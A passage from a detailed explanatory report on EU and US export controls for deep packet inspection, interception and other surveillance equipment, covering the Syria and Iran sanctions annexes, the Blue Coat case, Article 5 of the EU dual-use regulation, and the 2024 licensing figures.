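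The American definitions include disruption, so blocking a messaging service could fall within them if it helped the government commit serious abuses. Because they don't list products, they do not become outdated when the technology changes, but sellers have no description against which to check their equipment. Companies had to ask the EU before selling, but under the executive order they faced consequences after a sale, based on an official judgment of how the customer was likely to use the goods. A cautious company would avoid both countries altogether, though one that did no business in dollars or with American customers faced less risk.

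American export rules still apply to American goods when one foreign company resells them to another, whereas EU sanctions apply to EU citizens, companies incorporated in the EU and business done there.

### Restrictions that cut off ordinary users

Broad embargoes can also deprive people of the tools they use to get around censorship. In 2009 Microsoft switched off its instant-messaging service in Iran, Syria and three other countries under American sanctions, so the Iranian government did not have to block it. Google did not offer its Chrome browser for download in Iran until 2011.

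The Treasury tried to fix this with general licences, which anyone who meets the conditions can use without applying. In March 2010 it allowed companies to provide Iranians with free services for personal communication, such as email, chat and social networking. It issued a similar licence for Syria in August 2011. In May 2013 it extended the Iranian permission to paid services and to equipment such as phones and laptops. In September 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death in police custody, it issued another licence that added services such as video calls and cloud computing. This licence also dropped the requirement that communications be "personal", which had worried companies that could not tell what their users were discussing.

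That licence came twelve years after the first, and the licences did not bring every company back. In 2019 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea, citing American sanctions. It restored full service in Iran in 2021, after obtaining its own licence. Many companies will stay away even when the law allows the service, because they risk a large fine if they misread a general licence and lose very little money by turning away users in a poor and sanctioned country.

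The European annex probably did less damage of this kind. Its exclusion for retail software covers the programs most people use, and its closing note excludes phones and ordinary computers. Network equipment is a harder case, because operators need DPI to keep a crowded mobile network usable. Refusing to sell it to protect subscribers from surveillance may also leave them with slower connections. The 2012 articles on monitoring equipment have no exception for this. National authorities could approve such a sale only if they had no reasonable grounds to expect state monitoring, and that would have been difficult to conclude about most Syrian or Iranian operators.

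### Blue Coat's devices in Syria

The best-documented case of Western filtering equipment in Syria involved a product that already needed an American licence to be exported there. Blue Coat, a Californian company, made proxies, which are devices that fetch web pages for users and can block some of them. Businesses bought them to speed up browsing and to keep staff off certain sites.

In October 2011, an activist group called Telecomix published logs from Blue Coat devices on the Syrian state network. The company then acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were in Syria. It said it had shipped them to a distributor in Dubai, believing they were for a ministry in Iraq.

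The logs gave an unusually detailed view of national censorship. Abdelberi Chaabane and colleagues later analysed 600 gigabytes of them, recorded by seven of the devices that did the blocking. They found that the Syrian authorities blocked requests by address, site name, category and keyword. The authorities heavily censored instant messaging, but on social media they blocked particular pages and left most of the rest alone. Keyword rules also stopped harmless requests, such as those that happened to contain the word "proxy".

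BIS traced the devices' route through a buyer in the United Arab Emirates, which it added to the Entity List in December 2011 for sending them on to Syria. In April 2013 the distributor, Computerlinks FZCO, agreed to pay a civil penalty of $2.8 million, about twice the value of the equipment. According to BIS, the distributor knew that the goods were going to Syria but had told Blue Coat that the customers were an Iraqi ministry and an Afghan internet provider. BIS did not penalise Blue Coat.

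A better list of equipment would not have stopped these sales, because BIS already controlled the devices for their encryption and almost any American export to Syria needed a licence. An end-use test would not have helped much either, because Blue Coat was assessing the wrong customer, an Iraqi ministry that was a plausible buyer of web filters. Any control that depends on the destination or the customer, including the European embargo, fails if a middleman lies convincingly about both.

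The devices themselves were a better source of information. They sent automatic status messages to Blue Coat from Syrian internet addresses, but the company said it did not monitor where such messages came from. If it had compared those addresses with the destinations on its orders, it might have noticed the diversion within days of installation. This check is much easier than working out how a customer uses a device, because it requires only the device's rough location. An operator can evade it by switching the messages off or routing them through another country, but may then lose its updates.

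The sale was discovered too late to be undone. Blue Coat said it had cut the Syrian devices off from its updates and online filtering service but could not switch them off remotely. In 2013 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported finding Blue Coat devices on networks in Syria, Iran and Sudan.

The European rules might not have applied to the Dubai distributor even if they had existed in 2010, when the first orders were placed. Computerlinks FZCO belonged to a German group, but it was incorporated in Dubai and was reselling American goods. BIS could act because the United States had jurisdiction over the goods. For some later American sales to Syria and French sales to Libya, any remedy came through other proceedings.

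### What is in force in late 2026

The EU's restrictions on monitoring equipment for Syria have outlasted their original target, Bashar al-Assad's government, which rebels overthrew in December 2024. When the EU began to ease its sanctions in February 2025, it kept those on interception and surveillance software, according to Agence Europe's *EU suspends some of its restrictive measures*. In May 2025 it lifted the economic sanctions, except for measures "based on security grounds". The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1098* (2025) deleted 25 articles and eight annexes, including those on oil and power plants, but not the articles on monitoring equipment and services or the annex that names DPI.

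EU governments renewed the remaining sanctions on Syria on 18 May 2026, as The Brussels Times' *10 non-EU countries align with newly extended sanctions on Syria* (2026) reports. The sanctions now run until 1 June 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision 2013/255/CFSP* (2026) attributes the renewal to the risk that Assad's network could regain influence and to the unfinished political transition. On the same day, governments removed seven entities, including the defence and interior ministries, from the asset-freeze list, according to Reuters' *EU extends sanctions on former Assad regime for one year* (2026).

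A European company may therefore do ordinary business with the Syrian interior ministry, but still needs authorisation to sell it a DPI system. The test for granting that authorisation is less clear than it was in 2012. The original text requires refusal if "the Syrian regime" would do the monitoring, and an exporter might argue that this meant Assad's government. The ban on interception services refers to the State of Syria and its government, which plainly includes the new authorities. It would be strange if the two rules covered different governments, so a cautious exporter should assume that both apply to the present one.

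The Iranian measures have changed less. In March 2026 EU foreign ministers extended them until 13 April 2027, and The Brussels Times' *EU extends Iran human rights sanctions to 2027 amid escalating abuses* reports that the export ban still covers equipment for monitoring telecommunications. The sanctions list has grown to 269 individuals and 53 entities, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU sanctions against Iran*. It includes mobile operators, software companies and bodies involved in censorship. Selling the hypothetical box to one of those operators would breach the asset freeze, whether or not the annex covers blocking.

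### Later copies of the annex

The EU has reused the 2012 design at least four times. *Council Regulation (EU) 2017/2063* applied it to Venezuela, *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/647* to Myanmar, *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1030* to Belarus, and *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1485* to Russia. The structure stayed much the same, but the drafters changed the description of the annex and the reason for refusing a licence.

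| Country and year | What the annex is meant to include | Use that requires officials to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Syria and Iran, 2012 | Equipment that may be used for monitoring or interception | State monitoring or interception |
| Venezuela, 2017 | Equipment intended primarily for monitoring or interception | Internal repression by the state |
| Myanmar, 2018 | Equipment intended primarily for monitoring or interception | Internal repression by the state |
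| Belarus, 2021 | Equipment intended primarily for monitoring or interception | Repression by the state |
| Russia, 2024 | Equipment that could be misused for internal repression | Internal repression by the state |

The new refusal test is better suited to blocking than the 2012 wording, because an official who expects a ministry to silence a messaging service during protests can call that repression without having to show that anyone will read the messages. The new test may also permit some sales that the 2012 wording would have stopped, such as the sale of a system for intercepting suspected kidnappers' calls under a court order. However, an official might doubt that a government under sanctions would use the system only for that purpose.

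Makers of traffic-management boxes intend them primarily for managing traffic, so an exporter could cite the phrase "intended primarily" to argue that its box does not belong in the annex. Yet the annexes for Venezuela and Belarus name deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment without qualification. The Belarusian annex also adds intrusion software and code-breaking equipment, which brings its list to 16 kinds of items.

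After leaving the EU, Britain wrote its own version for Belarus. *The Republic of Belarus (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, in a schedule added in 2021, covers any goods that "can perform" deep packet inspection, alone or as part of a system. Because this tests capability, it covers an office firewall as well as the telecom operator's equipment.

The Russian regulation goes furthest. It keeps the list of equipment, including the closing note about interception and monitoring systems, and explicitly extends the ban on support to software embedded in the equipment. It requires national authorities to tell each other about refusals as well as approvals. Unlike the 2012 articles, it also allows them to approve equipment that EU telecom operators need to provide communication services in Russia. The EU was still using the regime in 2026, when the Council of the European Union prepared to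 add 11 people and five entities to its sanctions list.

Its most important addition is a catch-all clause that extends the prohibitions to unlisted equipment intended, even in part, for use in connection with internal repression in Russia. A company that learns of such a use must notify the authorities at once, but a company that had no reason to suspect it is not in breach. The clause largely removes the old dispute over whether a blocking device is a monitoring system, because an unlisted device is also covered if it is intended for repression. It also brings back the problem that the broad list had avoided, because sellers of unlisted equipment must again notice what their customers are planning.

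## The European Union's human-rights catch-all clause

The Russian clause of 2024 had a precedent in Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which sets common rules for exports of dual-use items. Article 5 is a catch-all clause on repression that has applied since September 2021 to exports to every country, sanctioned or not. An exporter has to work through four questions: whether the item is missing from the EU's control list, whether it is a "cyber-surveillance item", whether someone might intend to use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, and who knows or suspects this.

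The European Commission issued official guidance three years later, in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2659* (2024). *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*, a note by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, points out that the guidelines do not bind exporters. They are still the fullest account of how officials read the clause.

Suppose a company in an EU country agrees to sell 20 DPI boxes to a state-owned telephone operator in a country under no EU sanctions. The operator wants to relieve evening congestion and sell data packages for specific applications. The boxes can also copy one subscriber's traffic to a police interception system when a court orders it. The contract includes three years of software updates. Eighteen months after delivery, shortly before an election, the interior ministry orders the operator to block a messaging service.

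### The control list comes first

Article 5 covers only items not in Annex I, the EU's control list. The boxes are not internet surveillance systems under entry 5A001.j, because they do not map relationships, but their encryption might still put them on the list. The Council of the European Union notes that many commercial network products meet the list's encryption criteria.

In that case the sale falls under the ordinary licensing rules, and officials must still consider the intended end use and human rights. National authorities were already doing this for some encryption products before Article 5 existed. A box with strong encryption could therefore get a human-rights review that a similar box without it would not, although the encryption has nothing to do with blocking. The review is not certain, however, because a new general authorisation for encryption products lets exporters make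 many shipments under one standing permission (Bromley and Brockmann, *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, 2021).

The clause covers unlisted equipment only if it is a dual-use item, which EU law defines as an item with both civil and military uses. The European Commission wanted to add cyber-surveillance items to that definition, but governments refused. A company could therefore argue that a product useful only to the police is not a dual-use item.

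A pending court case may weaken that argument. An Austrian aircraft maker had permission to export a two-seat plane to Myanmar's air force in 2019, but the authorities blocked a similar export in 2023. In September 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, recommended reading "dual-use" broadly to account for security concerns and human-rights violations, according to Euractiv's *Un avis de la CJUE soutient une définition plus large des biens*. Her opinion does not bind the judges. The breadth of the definition matters little for general-purpose network equipment, because armies run networks too.

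### Design for covert surveillance

Under the regulation, a dual-use item counts as a cyber-surveillance item if it was "specially designed" to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer or telecommunications systems. This definition concerns what a product does and what its makers built it for, although Human Rights Watch (2026) describes it as harm-based. Harm becomes relevant only after an item meets the definition, so Article 5 contains an item test inside an end-use control.

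The boxes easily meet the functional part of the test. The Council of the European Union treats monitoring, extracting, collecting and analysing data as alternatives, so a product needs only one of these capabilities. The Council's examples of monitoring include tracking file sizes and packet traffic. The Wassenaar entry, by contrast, requires a product to meet all its conditions.

Design is the harder part, and the guidelines describe it in two ways. They first ask whether a product's technical features suit it to watching people covertly and make this objectively possible. They then set a stricter test, that covert surveillance must have been the product's main purpose. The boxes meet the first description because their copying function makes them suitable for covert surveillance, but they fail the second because the company developed them mainly to manage traffic. SIPRI relies on the second,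 and exporters will naturally do the same.

*The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, proposed a wider test before the guidelines appeared. The test comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's 1996 instructions for drafting control lists. Under it, a product is specially designed if its design includes "particular features to achieve" the relevant purpose. The copying function might then be enough to meet the test, because somebody had to build it for interception. The proposal depends partly on an assumption that a later, unpublished revision left the 1996 wording essentially unchanged. It would also cover many more products, since any traffic manager with an interception function might qualify.

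The company can also cite the regulation's preamble, which says that items used for "purely commercial applications", such as billing, marketing, service quality and network security, generally do not carry the relevant risks. The Council of the European Union goes further and concludes that such items are not specially designed for covert surveillance. Its example of something that might be used for surveillance but falls outside the definition is the monitoring of users' traffic.

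This is probably the company's best argument, but it is not conclusive. The preamble refers to how customers use an item, which a seller cannot guarantee, and a device that manages traffic but also reports dissidents to a ministry is not in purely commercial use. Officials would still have to show that its makers had designed it for surveillance.

The preamble also mentions deep packet inspection (DPI) as a source of risk, but only where an item is specially designed to enable it for covert surveillance. A leaked Commission draft from 2016 went further and named "DPI systems" as an example of surveillance technology. Van Daalen and colleagues report that the Commission's published proposal omitted the example.

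The company has a weaker argument that the surveillance is not "covert". Under the guidelines, surveillance is covert if people cannot objectively expect it and so have no chance to avoid it or change their behaviour. Subscribers cannot see a device in an exchange building. The operator could disclose its traffic management in its terms of service, but that might not be enough. For devices in public places, the Council of the European Union accepts that surveillance can be covert if someone diverts the data to a purpose unknown to the people affected. The same reasoning would apply if the operator passed traffic records to the ministry.

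Read literally, this test has the odd result that surveillance in the worst police states would not count as covert, because everyone there expects it. Van Daalen and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by treating surveillance as covert if a person does not know whether and how someone is using information about her to target her specifically.

### Deep packet inspection as a component

A DPI product might also come under Article 5 as part of a larger system. Under the guidelines, exporters should consider whether a product could be a component of a system that might be misused. SIPRI infers that the clause could apply to DPI components that a company sells as civilian products and a customer later builds into a surveillance system. It adds that the component must itself be specially designed for covert surveillance.

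Few ordinary components will meet that condition. A company that sells the same classification software to makers of firewalls and traffic managers can easily show that surveillance was not its main purpose. Under the guidelines, exporters also reach the question about components only after considering whether the product is a cyber-surveillance item, so the question may add nothing for a product already found not to be one. The Council of the European Union excludes some monitoring equipment that needs artificial intelligence or big-data tools to become useful for surveillance, but accepts that the complete system might qualify. The duty would then fall on whoever exports the complete system.

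The Qosmos ixMachine is a borderline case. The ordinary version would probably fall outside Article 5, but the "LI Edition" for lawful interception might fall inside, since a suspect does not normally know about a wiretap. Any difference in treatment would depend mainly on why Qosmos made each version.

DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology trade association, asked for a statement that general-purpose computing and networking items were out of scope, and for an explanation of what component makers had to do. The final guidelines exclude routers, switches and similar equipment whose encryption is used only for operation, administration or maintenance, but advise exporters to "remain vigilant" because of reports of misuse. Companies also asked for case studies, but SIPRI notes that the guidelines contain none, so a maker of DPI components has no official example to compare its product with.

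### Repression and serious violations

Under the main-purpose test, the 20 boxes are probably not cyber-surveillance items, so the company does not need to apply the rest of Article 5 to them. To see how the rest works, suppose the operator also orders a software module that secretly records which subscribers read an opposition news channel. The company writes it specially for this customer. The module's main purpose is covert surveillance, so it counts as a cyber-surveillance item.

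The company must now consider how the customer will use the module. The guidelines use the definition of "internal repression" in the EU's common rules on arms exports, which includes torture, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major violations of the rights in international treaties. Whether a violation is serious depends on its nature and consequences. Widespread or systematic violations usually count as serious, and a single violation can too if it has severe effects on the victim. Findings by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe are significant evidence but not essential. Humanitarian law protects people in armed conflict, so it would matter mainly if the operator's country were at war.

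Article 5 covers use "in connection with" these abuses, so the module does not have to harm anyone directly. The connection is clear if the police use the records to find readers and detain them arbitrarily. Article 5 also applies if the customer intends the items only "in part" for such use, so the company cannot excuse the sale by showing that the operator will mostly use the module to detect fraud.

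A similar module could have a lawful use, such as tracing suspected kidnappers under a court order. The Council of the European Union accepts restrictions on rights if they have a basis in law and are necessary and proportionate. To judge which use is more likely, exporters should look at the human-rights record of the customer and the country. But a country that has never used tanks against protesters may still tap journalists' phones. SIPRI points out that the arms-export guidance was written for military equipment and does not explain how to assess a government's record with surveillance tools.

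### What the seller has to know

Article 5 can lead to a licence requirement in three ways, and each depends on a different degree of knowledge.

| Who acts | What they must know or suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The licensing authority | The items are, or may be, intended for abuse | The authority informs the exporter, who then needs a licence |
| The exporter | The items are intended for abuse | The exporter notifies the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
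| The exporter, where national law goes further | There are grounds for suspecting that the items are, or may be, intended for abuse | The exporter needs a licence |

Officials can thus require a licence even when the exporter has no duty to report. They can act when abuse is only a possible aim, perhaps on the basis of intelligence that the company has never seen. In practice, they make a formal decision and send the exporter a letter, according to van Daalen and colleagues.

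The exporter's own duty begins only when the exporter is "aware, according to its due diligence findings", of the intended abuse. The Council of the European Union interprets this as requiring positive knowledge, so the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. A member state can lower the threshold to suspicion by national law, so an exporter's duty depends partly on which member state it is in.

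If the company reads that the operator's government jailed several bloggers last year, it has reason to look more closely, but the news does not establish what the module is for. If the operator then asks whether the module can sort readers by home address, the company probably has grounds for suspicion. An email explaining that the police need the addresses for arrests before the election would give the company positive knowledge, and it would have to notify the authority. Article 5 sets no deadline for the authority's decision and does not expressly require the company to hold the goods in the meantime, though a prudent company would.

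European exporters also have to take steps to learn about the risks, because under the guidelines awareness "cannot be assimilated to passivity." The European approach requires more inquiry than the American rules, which count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but it sets a higher threshold for reporting what the company finds.

The wording has a weakness when a company makes no inquiries. Such a company has no due diligence findings, so on a literal reading it cannot be aware of anything "according to" them. Van Daalen and colleagues report that national governments see the clause as implying a duty to investigate, which would prevent companies from benefiting from their own neglect. Van Daalen and colleagues themselves favour a full human-rights impact assessment, with a written record even when the company concludes that its product is not a cyber-surveillance item.

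The European red flags are more relevant to surveillance than the American ones. In the guidelines, the Council of the European Union tells exporters to watch for these signs, among others:

- Someone has misused a similar item for repression, or has used the item for unlawful surveillance of an EU country or citizen.
- The sale includes items that could help to set up, customise or configure a system with a known record of abuse.
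- The customer has an obvious relationship with a foreign government that has a record of repression.
- The customer belongs to armed forces that took part in a conflict involving repression.
- The customer has exported surveillance items to countries where their use led to repression.

The state-owned operator would raise the third of these flags because of its ownership alone, if its government had such a record. So would most state telephone companies in repressive countries. The flag is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not show whether an order is for traffic management or surveillance.

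If the authority requires a licence for the module, the company normally has to supply a statement of its end use. According to *EU* (2024), an edition of the regulation by the compliance service Respectus, licences for a single customer usually last up to two years, and officials can suspend or revoke them. If officials refuse a licence, they must inform the other member states. Officials elsewhere must consult the authority that refused before approving an essentially identical sale, though they may still approve it if they explain why. This makes it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient authority than it was under the 2012 embargo articles, which did not require countries to report refusals.

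If all member states agree that essentially identical transactions need a licence, the Commission publishes details of the item and, where appropriate, the destination. Bromley and Brockmann see this as a way to create an EU list of cyber-surveillance items, although every government has a veto.

### When the ministry orders a block

In the original example, where the sale did not include the surveillance module, the ministry has publicly ordered the operator to block the messaging service, and the company is still supplying updates. Article 5 concerns items that an exporter "proposes to export", so the order does not affect the 20 boxes already delivered. But sending software abroad electronically counts as an export, so the company has to consider each update separately.

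An update that helps the boxes recognise the messaging service is useful for blocking it, but it is not a cyber-surveillance item because its makers did not design it to watch anyone covertly. The drafting history supports this conclusion, since the definition the Commission proposed in 2016 included tools for "incapacitating or damaging" a system and the final text omits those words. Van Daalen and colleagues conclude that jamming communications, distorting information and damaging systems are not surveillance, and the guidelines also exclude phone jammers. Neither source discusses DPI equipment used only for blocking, but the same reasoning applies to it.

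Analysis is one of the four activities in the definition, but it counts only as a means of covert surveillance. The boxes must analyse traffic before they can block it, but examining a connection for a moment, dropping it and keeping no record is not surveillance of a person in any ordinary sense. An official would have a stronger case for applying the definition if the box logged the name of everyone who tried to use the service, and a still stronger one if its makers had added the log for the police.

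It makes little difference whether the ministry announces the block. If the operator slowed the service without telling users, and they blamed their phones, the interference would be covert but still not surveillance.

| What the company supplies | Cyber-surveillance item? | Must it report known plans for repression under Article 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boxes for managing traffic | Probably not | No |
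| The same boxes, for blocking a messaging service | Probably not | No |
| A module for secretly recording who reads a news channel | Probably | Yes |

The gap comes from the item test, since the description of prohibited uses is broad enough to include censorship. The guidelines list freedom of expression and assembly among the rights at stake, and silencing a messaging service during an election could be a serious violation of both. But Article 5 applies only to cyber-surveillance items. Even if the exporter's sales director had a written order from the ministry to silence the opposition, the company would have no duty under the article to report it, and the authority could not use the clause to require a licence.

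A member state could use Article 9 instead. It allows a government to prohibit or require a licence for exports of unlisted dual-use items because of human-rights concerns, and it does not mention surveillance. The Netherlands used an earlier version of this power to control exports of certain chemicals to Iraq, according to van Daalen and colleagues. If a government puts blocking equipment on its published national control list, Article 10 allows other member states to require a licence for it too, by informing an exporter of a use that concerns them. To list the equipment, the first government would have to define it without including every traffic manager and firewall.

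The regulation's controls on technical assistance cover weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment, but not repression. The company's engineers could therefore travel to the ministry and write the blocking rules or configure the surveillance module without a licence under those controls, even though the company needed a licence to export the module. The Syrian embargo, by contrast, requires authorisation for technical assistance with the equipment it covers.

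## How predictable and how effective the European clause has been

Article 5 took just over four years to negotiate, and the negotiations help explain why it describes abuse broadly but equipment narrowly. The European Commission proposed the new regulation in September 2016, after researchers reported that governments in Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and elsewhere were using European spyware.

### The dispute over the 2016 proposal

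The Commission wanted a European list of surveillance items beyond those agreed at Wassenaar, starting with monitoring centres and data-retention systems. It also wanted a human-rights catch-all clause for any unlisted dual-use item, whether or not it was a surveillance item. The clause would have applied when the buyer was responsible for serious violations and there was evidence that it had used similar items to commit them. The 20 DPI boxes in the earlier example could have needed a licence under this proposal if the operator had such a record.

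Technology companies objected that the catch-all created legal uncertainty. Exporters would have to judge whether a foreign ministry was likely to commit "serious violations", which is closer to a diplomat's work than an exporter's, and a company that judged wrongly may face prosecution. National authorities could also interpret the words differently. The companies objected to the European list because it would not bind American, Israeli and Chinese suppliers, so a refused customer could buy elsewhere.

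Parliament and human-rights groups answered that lists fall behind. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) explains that under the old rules, a new surveillance technology could remain unregulated until the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added it to their control list, which can take a long time. SIPRI gives the example of services that trick phone networks into revealing a subscriber's location. An American senator has proposed adding them to the list, but political divisions among the members make this unlikely to happen soon.

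In 2012 Parliament's foreign affairs committee asked for better monitoring of exports used for censorship, including those "aimed at blocking websites" and filtering search results, as well as of surveillance tools. By the time Parliament voted on the Commission's proposal in January 2018, the argument was mostly about surveillance. The German member Bernd Lange complained in the debate that hardly anyone knew which exports governments approved, and asked governments to publish the information every quarter.

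National governments were divided. In June 2019 they agreed on a negotiating position that left out both the European list and the new catch-all. The final deal, reached in November 2020, brought the catch-all back but limited it to cyber-surveillance items.

Human-rights groups won a clause that applies to every destination and a public annual report with separate figures on surveillance items. Industry avoided the European list and the wider clause, and sellers must report only when they know of the intended abuse. Companies also gained new general authorisations, which let them export certain goods without applying each time. DIHK, the umbrella body for Germany's chambers of commerce, says it pressed for these simplifications. More than 150 exporters used the new authorisation for encryption products in 2024.

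The complaint about competitors was legally accurate. According to the law firm Akin Gump, this is one of the few areas where the EU controls items that the United States does not, since American surveillance controls cover only items on the multilateral lists. How many sales European companies have lost as a result depends on how often anyone uses the clause.

### Countries where suspicion is enough

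Article 5(3) also lets governments lower the exporter's threshold from knowledge to suspicion in their own countries. Article 4(3) lets them do the same for the older catch-all clauses on weapons of mass destruction and military uses. The two provisions are easy to confuse, and countries have used them differently. The table is based on the information note on national measures that the European Union published in May 2026.

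| Where suspicion triggers a licence requirement | Countries |
|---|---|
| For repression (Article 5(3)) and for weapons and military uses (Article 4(3)) | Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden, and part of Belgium |
| Only for weapons and military uses (Article 4(3)) | Austria, Czech Republic, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg |
| For neither | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain |

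Fifteen countries, plus part of Belgium, have extended the weapons and military clauses to cases where the exporter only suspects a covered use, but only nine and part of Belgium have done so for surveillance. Human Rights Watch counts France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain among Europe's largest exporters of cyber-surveillance items, and of these only Italy has adopted the stricter surveillance rule.

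National rules vary more than the table shows. In Belgium, the rule applies in Flanders and Wallonia but not in Brussels. Bulgaria reports that it has adopted the extension, but the provision it cites requires a licence where "the conditions" of Article 5 are met and does not mention suspicion. Estonia has adopted neither extension, but it can require permission on human-rights grounds for brokering unlisted goods (arranging their sale between two other countries).

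In the earlier example, the state-owned operator's question about sorting readers by home address probably gave the supplier of the surveillance module grounds for suspicion. A supplier in Milan would then need a licence, while one in Munich would have to notify the authorities only if it was aware of the intended abuse. A company with offices in both cities might be tempted to sign the contract in Munich.

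The gap between the two is narrower than it looks, because the German authorities do not accept every claim of ignorance. BAFA, the German export control office, warned in an October 2021 leaflet on Article 5 that deliberately ignoring an obvious sign of misuse may be "tantamount to awareness" and that "passivity does not protect", as quoted by Human Rights Watch. It also urged exporters to find out about the general state of human rights in the destination country, according to WorldECR's *BAFA Publishes Interpretive Doc on EU 821 ‘Catch-All’* (2021). Under this guidance, the Munich supplier could not safely ship the module and leave the operator's question unanswered.

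BAFA's *Leaflet on Art. 5 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation* is a non-binding recommendation, and it concerns signs that any exporter would have noticed. A weaker sign, such as an official's vague remark about "problem users", might amount to suspicion in Italy but create no duty in Germany.

While the EU's guidelines were still a draft, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked in *On the Guidelines for export of cyber-surveillance items* for changes that would create legal clarity. When the final version appeared in October 2024, SIPRI wrote that use of the clause had been "limited to date", and thought that one likely reason was that exporters did not understand how to apply it. If so, the lack of predictability has harmed exporters and also made the clause less effective, because it relies on companies knowing when to come forward.

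### The licensing figures for 2024

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is the best public evidence on how governments use these controls, and an accompanying staff document breaks down the figures. In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items.

| Type of item | Applications in 2024 |
|---|---:|
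| Telecommunications interception systems | 233 |
| Communication monitoring software | 46 |
| Intrusion software | 18 |
| Internet surveillance systems | 11 |
| Other listed items that can be used for surveillance | 4 |
| Not assigned to any type | 8 |
| **Total** | **320** |

The eight applications in the second-last row are the difference between the total and the published categories. Those categories all concern items on the EU control list, so at most these eight, or 2.5% of the total, concerned products that needed a licence because of the catch-all. Unlisted items have no row of their own, although the European Commission says its annual report has to include them. A group of experts from the Commission and member states decides case by case whether an unlisted product counts as a cyber-surveillance item.

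The true number may be lower. Luxembourg, for example, is listed among the countries that granted authorisations but not in any row for applications by type, so a gap in its reporting may account for some of the eight.

Other catch-all clauses produced more licences. Member states reported 161 authorisations in 2024 for unlisted goods other than surveillance items, 48 of them in the Czech Republic. The comparison is rough because these clauses are older and cover a much wider range of goods, but it suggests that exporters and officials can make a catch-all work when they know what to look for.

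A small number of applications does not prove that Article 5 has failed. A company that learns of a planned abuse may abandon the sale, or an official may discourage it by phone before it applies. A company also files no application if it notifies the authority and the authority decides that no licence is needed. But the number could also be small because companies failed to recognise their products as cyber-surveillance items. The figures are therefore not evidence that the clause has prevented much abuse or that European industry has lost many sales because of it.

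Internet surveillance systems, the equipment in entry 5A001.j, accounted for only 11 applications, from companies in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Most of the licensing work concerned equipment for intercepting mobile communications, which has its own entry.

In 2024, officials granted 293 authorisations for surveillance items and refused 13 applications, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023. Refusals fell from 5.7% of decisions to 4.2%. With numbers this small, a few difficult customers could account for the change. The decisions also do not match each year's applications exactly, because officials may decide on an application the year after it arrives, and companies sometimes withdraw theirs.

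The applications concerned 71 destinations, from Canada and Norway to Azerbaijan, Egypt, Libya and Turkmenistan. The EU adopted its monitoring-equipment annex for six countries, and none of them is on the list, perhaps because companies see little point in applying to sell to a country under such sanctions. The published figures do not break down refusals by country, so the list shows only that somebody applied to export to each destination.

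The enforcement figures also can't be used to judge how well Article 5 works, because they cover all dual-use goods and don't count surveillance technology separately. Member states reported 270 breaches of their export control rules in 2024, up from 192, and 144 penalties.

### Exports to Azerbaijan and Rwanda

Human Rights Watch tried to fill some of these gaps by asking licensing authorities in all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven countries supplied it. Eight authorities, including two regional authorities from the same country, said they had reported no exports of surveillance items in the past five years. The others refused, except for one that did not reply.

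The documents were spreadsheets with totals and country codes, but the researchers could sometimes work out which items had gone to which countries. Bulgaria listed authorisations by destination, and its data showed that it had allowed exports of intrusion software, telecommunications interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. For 2023, Poland reported applications only for interception systems, and no refusals. Rwanda was among the destinations, so Poland must have approved interception systems for Rwanda.

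Before these sales, security researchers had documented Azerbaijani surveillance of journalists and activists, and Rwandan authorities had reportedly been using Pegasus, an Israeli spyware product, against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The data does not identify the exporters, the products or the agencies that received them, and Human Rights Watch does not link either shipment to a particular victim.

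The Bulgarian economy ministry told Human Rights Watch that it does not allow exports that conflict with human-rights commitments, but it would not discuss the sales to Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. The Polish ministry said that several agencies had examined the risk of misuse and found none, which is surprising for interception equipment for Rwanda. The buyer might be subject to proper judicial oversight, but the ministry did not say so.

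These exports are a poor test of the catch-all, because Article 5 covers only unlisted items. Intrusion software and telecommunications interception systems are on the control list. The exporters needed licences regardless of what they knew about their customers, and officials in Sofia and Warsaw could have refused them. A clearer catch-all, or a suspicion rule in every member state, would therefore have made no difference.

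If the decisions were wrong, the failure was in the licensing of listed items, because officials can still approve the sale of an item on a control list. The EU's common rules on arms exports require governments to refuse a licence when there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods for internal repression. For dual-use items, officials must only take those rules into account, along with other factors such as the intended end use. Human Rights Watch argues that this duty to consider human rights is too weak, and the two cases support its argument.

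Its Swedish example is more about the definition in Article 5. The company MSAB sells devices that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents, and trade records show exports to India every year from 2023. The Swedish licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that such devices may fall outside the definition of cyber-surveillance items because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. People usually know when the police have taken their phone. Human Rights Watch calls this a loophole because the devices can extract messages, contacts and location records. However, it found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had misused MSAB's products.

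This may also explain an odd gap in the 2024 data. Mulassano's *Dual-use goods* points out that member states recorded no applications for forensic and investigative tools, although these are one of the categories in the EU's guidelines. The zero probably reflects how officials classify the devices more than how many Europe exports. A phone-extraction device could still need a licence for another reason, such as its ability to defeat encryption, without appearing in the surveillance figures.

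### What governments publish

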